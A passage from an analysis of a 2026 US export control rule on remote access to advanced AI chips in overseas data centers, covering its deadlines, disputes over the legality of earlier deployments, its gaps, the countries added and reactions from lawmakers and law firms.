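BIS wrote that a data center without a license by the deadline would "face future export restrictions", but didn't say in the same passage that continuing the service would itself violate the EAR. The wording resembles its May 2025 threat to put foreign companies on the Entity List even if they had broken no rule. BIS may have been unsure whether it could penalize an owner just for continuing the service. It could still argue that a renewed lease, a larger allocation or a new Chinese customer is a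 change of use, and bring an ordinary enforcement case.

The Singapore lessor in the translation example can apply for a license, reduce the lease from 4,000 H100s to about 750, or end it. If the lessor has other Chinese customers, it may have to cut the lease further. It could also ignore the deadline and run the cluster until the chips wear out, but a company that expects to stay in the business is unlikely to do that.

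Chip sellers got a shorter grace period. Morrison Foerster mentions a conditional 30-day clause for qualifying shipments that were already on their way.

### Whether earlier deployments were legal

Morrison Foerster writes that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data center deployments that gave companies from D:5 countries or Macau remote access. The dispute is about whether some of these deployments already needed a license. This matters because BIS can penalize a supplier for a past shipment only if the shipment required a license at the time.

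The argument that a license was necessary depends on the word "for". Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license for advanced chips that are, in the words of § 744.23, "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. "For" can be broader than "to". If a leasing company buys a car because a particular customer ordered it, most people would say the car is for the customer, even though the leasing company owns it. By the same reasoning, a cluster that a Singapore company buys to fill a signed order from a Chinese company is for the Chinese company. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security calls its new control "a logical extension of existing controls" and points to this requirement.

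But the example BIS gave in the same sentence of § 744.23 was a Chinese-headquartered cloud or data server provider located abroad, which gets the chips itself rather than logging in to someone else's. BIS's 2009 position on rentals also counts against the broader reading. Wiley Rein concludes from that position that before the new rule, US export controls "did not bar" data centers from providing remote access to places where the chips themselves would need a license.

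BIS's conduct supports that conclusion too. When it introduced the headquarters test in 2023, it asked the public what to do about IaaS, which it would have had little reason to ask if the test already covered rentals. BIS also calls the new control an extension, which suggests that the old one did not cover as much.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in its guidance of May 31, 2026 that the guidance didn't require "bona fide operators of data centers" to stop using or servicing advanced chips "until further notice". An operator could take this as permission to continue. BIS could reply that it was only postponing the question, that the permission covered only operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR, and that its 90-day deadline is the "further notice".

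The facts of each deployment probably matter more than either general position. BIS has a plausible argument about a cluster that a provider ordered for one known Chinese customer, as Aolani planned to do for ByteDance. Its argument is much weaker for a provider that bought chips for general use in 2024 and signed a Chinese customer a year later, because those chips weren't meant for any particular customer when they were sold.

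The dispute makes the 90-day provision riskier for operators. To get a license, an operator has to tell BIS about its Chinese customers, and the application could become evidence that an earlier shipment was illegal. In its May guidance, BIS also referred readers to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. An operator with a built-to-order cluster may want legal advice on that risk and on voluntary disclosure before it applies for a license.

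### Where the control stops

**Data centers in the United States.** BIS describes the rule's target as "overseas data centers", and the way the rule is written also excludes American ones. If an American provider installs H100s in Virginia and rents them to a company in Hangzhou, nobody exports or reexports the chips, and a transfer (in-country) takes place only within a foreign country. On this reading, a Chinese company that can no longer rent 4,000 H100s in Malaysia could rent them in Virginia without anyone needing a license under § 744.24. The US government might prefer this, because it can investigate an American provider more easily than a Malaysian one. But the rule would then keep the computing power only from Chinese companies that can't or won't use American data centers. If a foreign site were linked to the one in Virginia, it's unclear whether the American chips would count toward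 the foreign site's total.

**Rentals below the threshold.** A Chinese company can rent 750 H100s from each of ten providers without a license, for a total of 7,500 chips. None of the providers passes the threshold if the data centers aren't linked and the providers have no other Chinese customers.

Splitting work across sites suits running a finished model, because each site can answer different users' questions. Training a single large model is harder to split, though CSET had warned that developers were learning to do it. A customer might connect the sites with its own software, which could make them "linked" in the everyday sense. But the operators might not know about each other, and without that knowledge they wouldn't need licenses. BIS could have addressed this by counting all of a customer's rentals together, but providers would then have needed a way to share information, like the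 cryptographic method that Heim and Egan proposed.

A Chinese company could rent through a Singapore company that it secretly controls. If the provider doesn't know this and has no reason to suspect it, the provider hasn't violated the control. BIS tries to limit such cases by requiring data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau. These checks are broader than the license test, which depends only on the location of the headquarters and the ultimate parent. The provider's checks should reveal a 30 percent Chinese shareholder in a Singapore company, for example, but that stake wouldn't necessarily mean the provider needs a license.

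Morgan Lewis regards BIS's growing emphasis on the full definition of knowledge as the most important trend in enforcement. A provider whose new Singaporean customer has no website, two employees and a $50 million budget for chips would have trouble claiming that it suspected nothing. What a provider should do is less clear when a company really has moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore. Unless an ultimate parent remains in China, the company seems to fall outside the test, even if most of its engineers are still in Beijing.

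**Chips outside US jurisdiction.** Section 744.24 applies only to items subject to the EAR. These still include Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips because BIS kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which Morrison Foerster considers a major development. A data center could avoid the control by using advanced chips made entirely without US technology, but few if any are available in large numbers. It could also use any number of chips too weak to fall under 3A090.

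**US persons.** The control covers items and their movement. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of changes includes a new duty for US persons, so an American engineer who maintains a Malaysian cluster for a Chinese chatbot developer is still not supporting a use listed in § 744.6. But if the cluster's owner needed a license and didn't get one, the engineer could be violating a separate EAR prohibition on knowingly servicing an item involved in a violation.

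### Five more countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Stan (2026) describes the reporting as monthly in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Suppliers to a non-American company like Aolani need a license for any new B200s in Malaysia, even if the chips will serve Malaysian customers, and BIS can now attach conditions about remote users to that license. BIS also formally repealed most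 of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on AI model weights. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS restored the earlier license requirements for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

### Who wrote the rule, and reactions to it

In its press release, BIS (2026) said, unusually, that it hadn't written the rule, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed the work. ECRA gives the Commerce Department authority over these controls, and BIS normally drafts them. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The arrangement may complicate the rule's interpretation, because BIS has to answer exporters' questions and decide on licenses, but officials elsewhere chose the threshold and the exemption.

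Drafting of the rule seems to have begun before the Nvidia scandal. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, citing two people familiar with the process, reported that the Commerce Department was completing a long-awaited rule. The scandal may still have affected the timing, since BIS announced the rule days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over ties to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

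BIS issued the 132-page document as an interim final rule, so it took effect without prior public comment. Johnson describes the department as "rushing" to put the restrictions in place. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS can revise the rule afterwards.

Representative John Moolenaar, a sponsor of the Cloud Security Act and chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule on the day of its release. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he called it "an important step" and said that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years. "Loophole" usually means a lawful way around a rule, so the word is awkward for anyone arguing that the earlier rentals were illegal.

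The law firms that advise the industry were more concerned about the practical effects. Morrison Foerster wrote that some of the revisions were unexpected and would have major implications for many industries. It urged data center operators, cloud providers, chip designers and foundries to review their contracts and customer checks promptly, and to consider raising concerns with BIS directly or through trade associations. Wiley Rein advised companies to update their compliance procedures.

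With the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned governments that host large data centers that the Commerce Department would look for countries that tolerate evasion. The department might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system, and it might also put the companies involved on the Entity List. A government in Southeast Asia that never adopted a control on remote access therefore has a reason to help enforce the American one. Import restrictions are an especially broad threat because they could hurt exporters of furniture or palm oil who have nothing to do with data centers.
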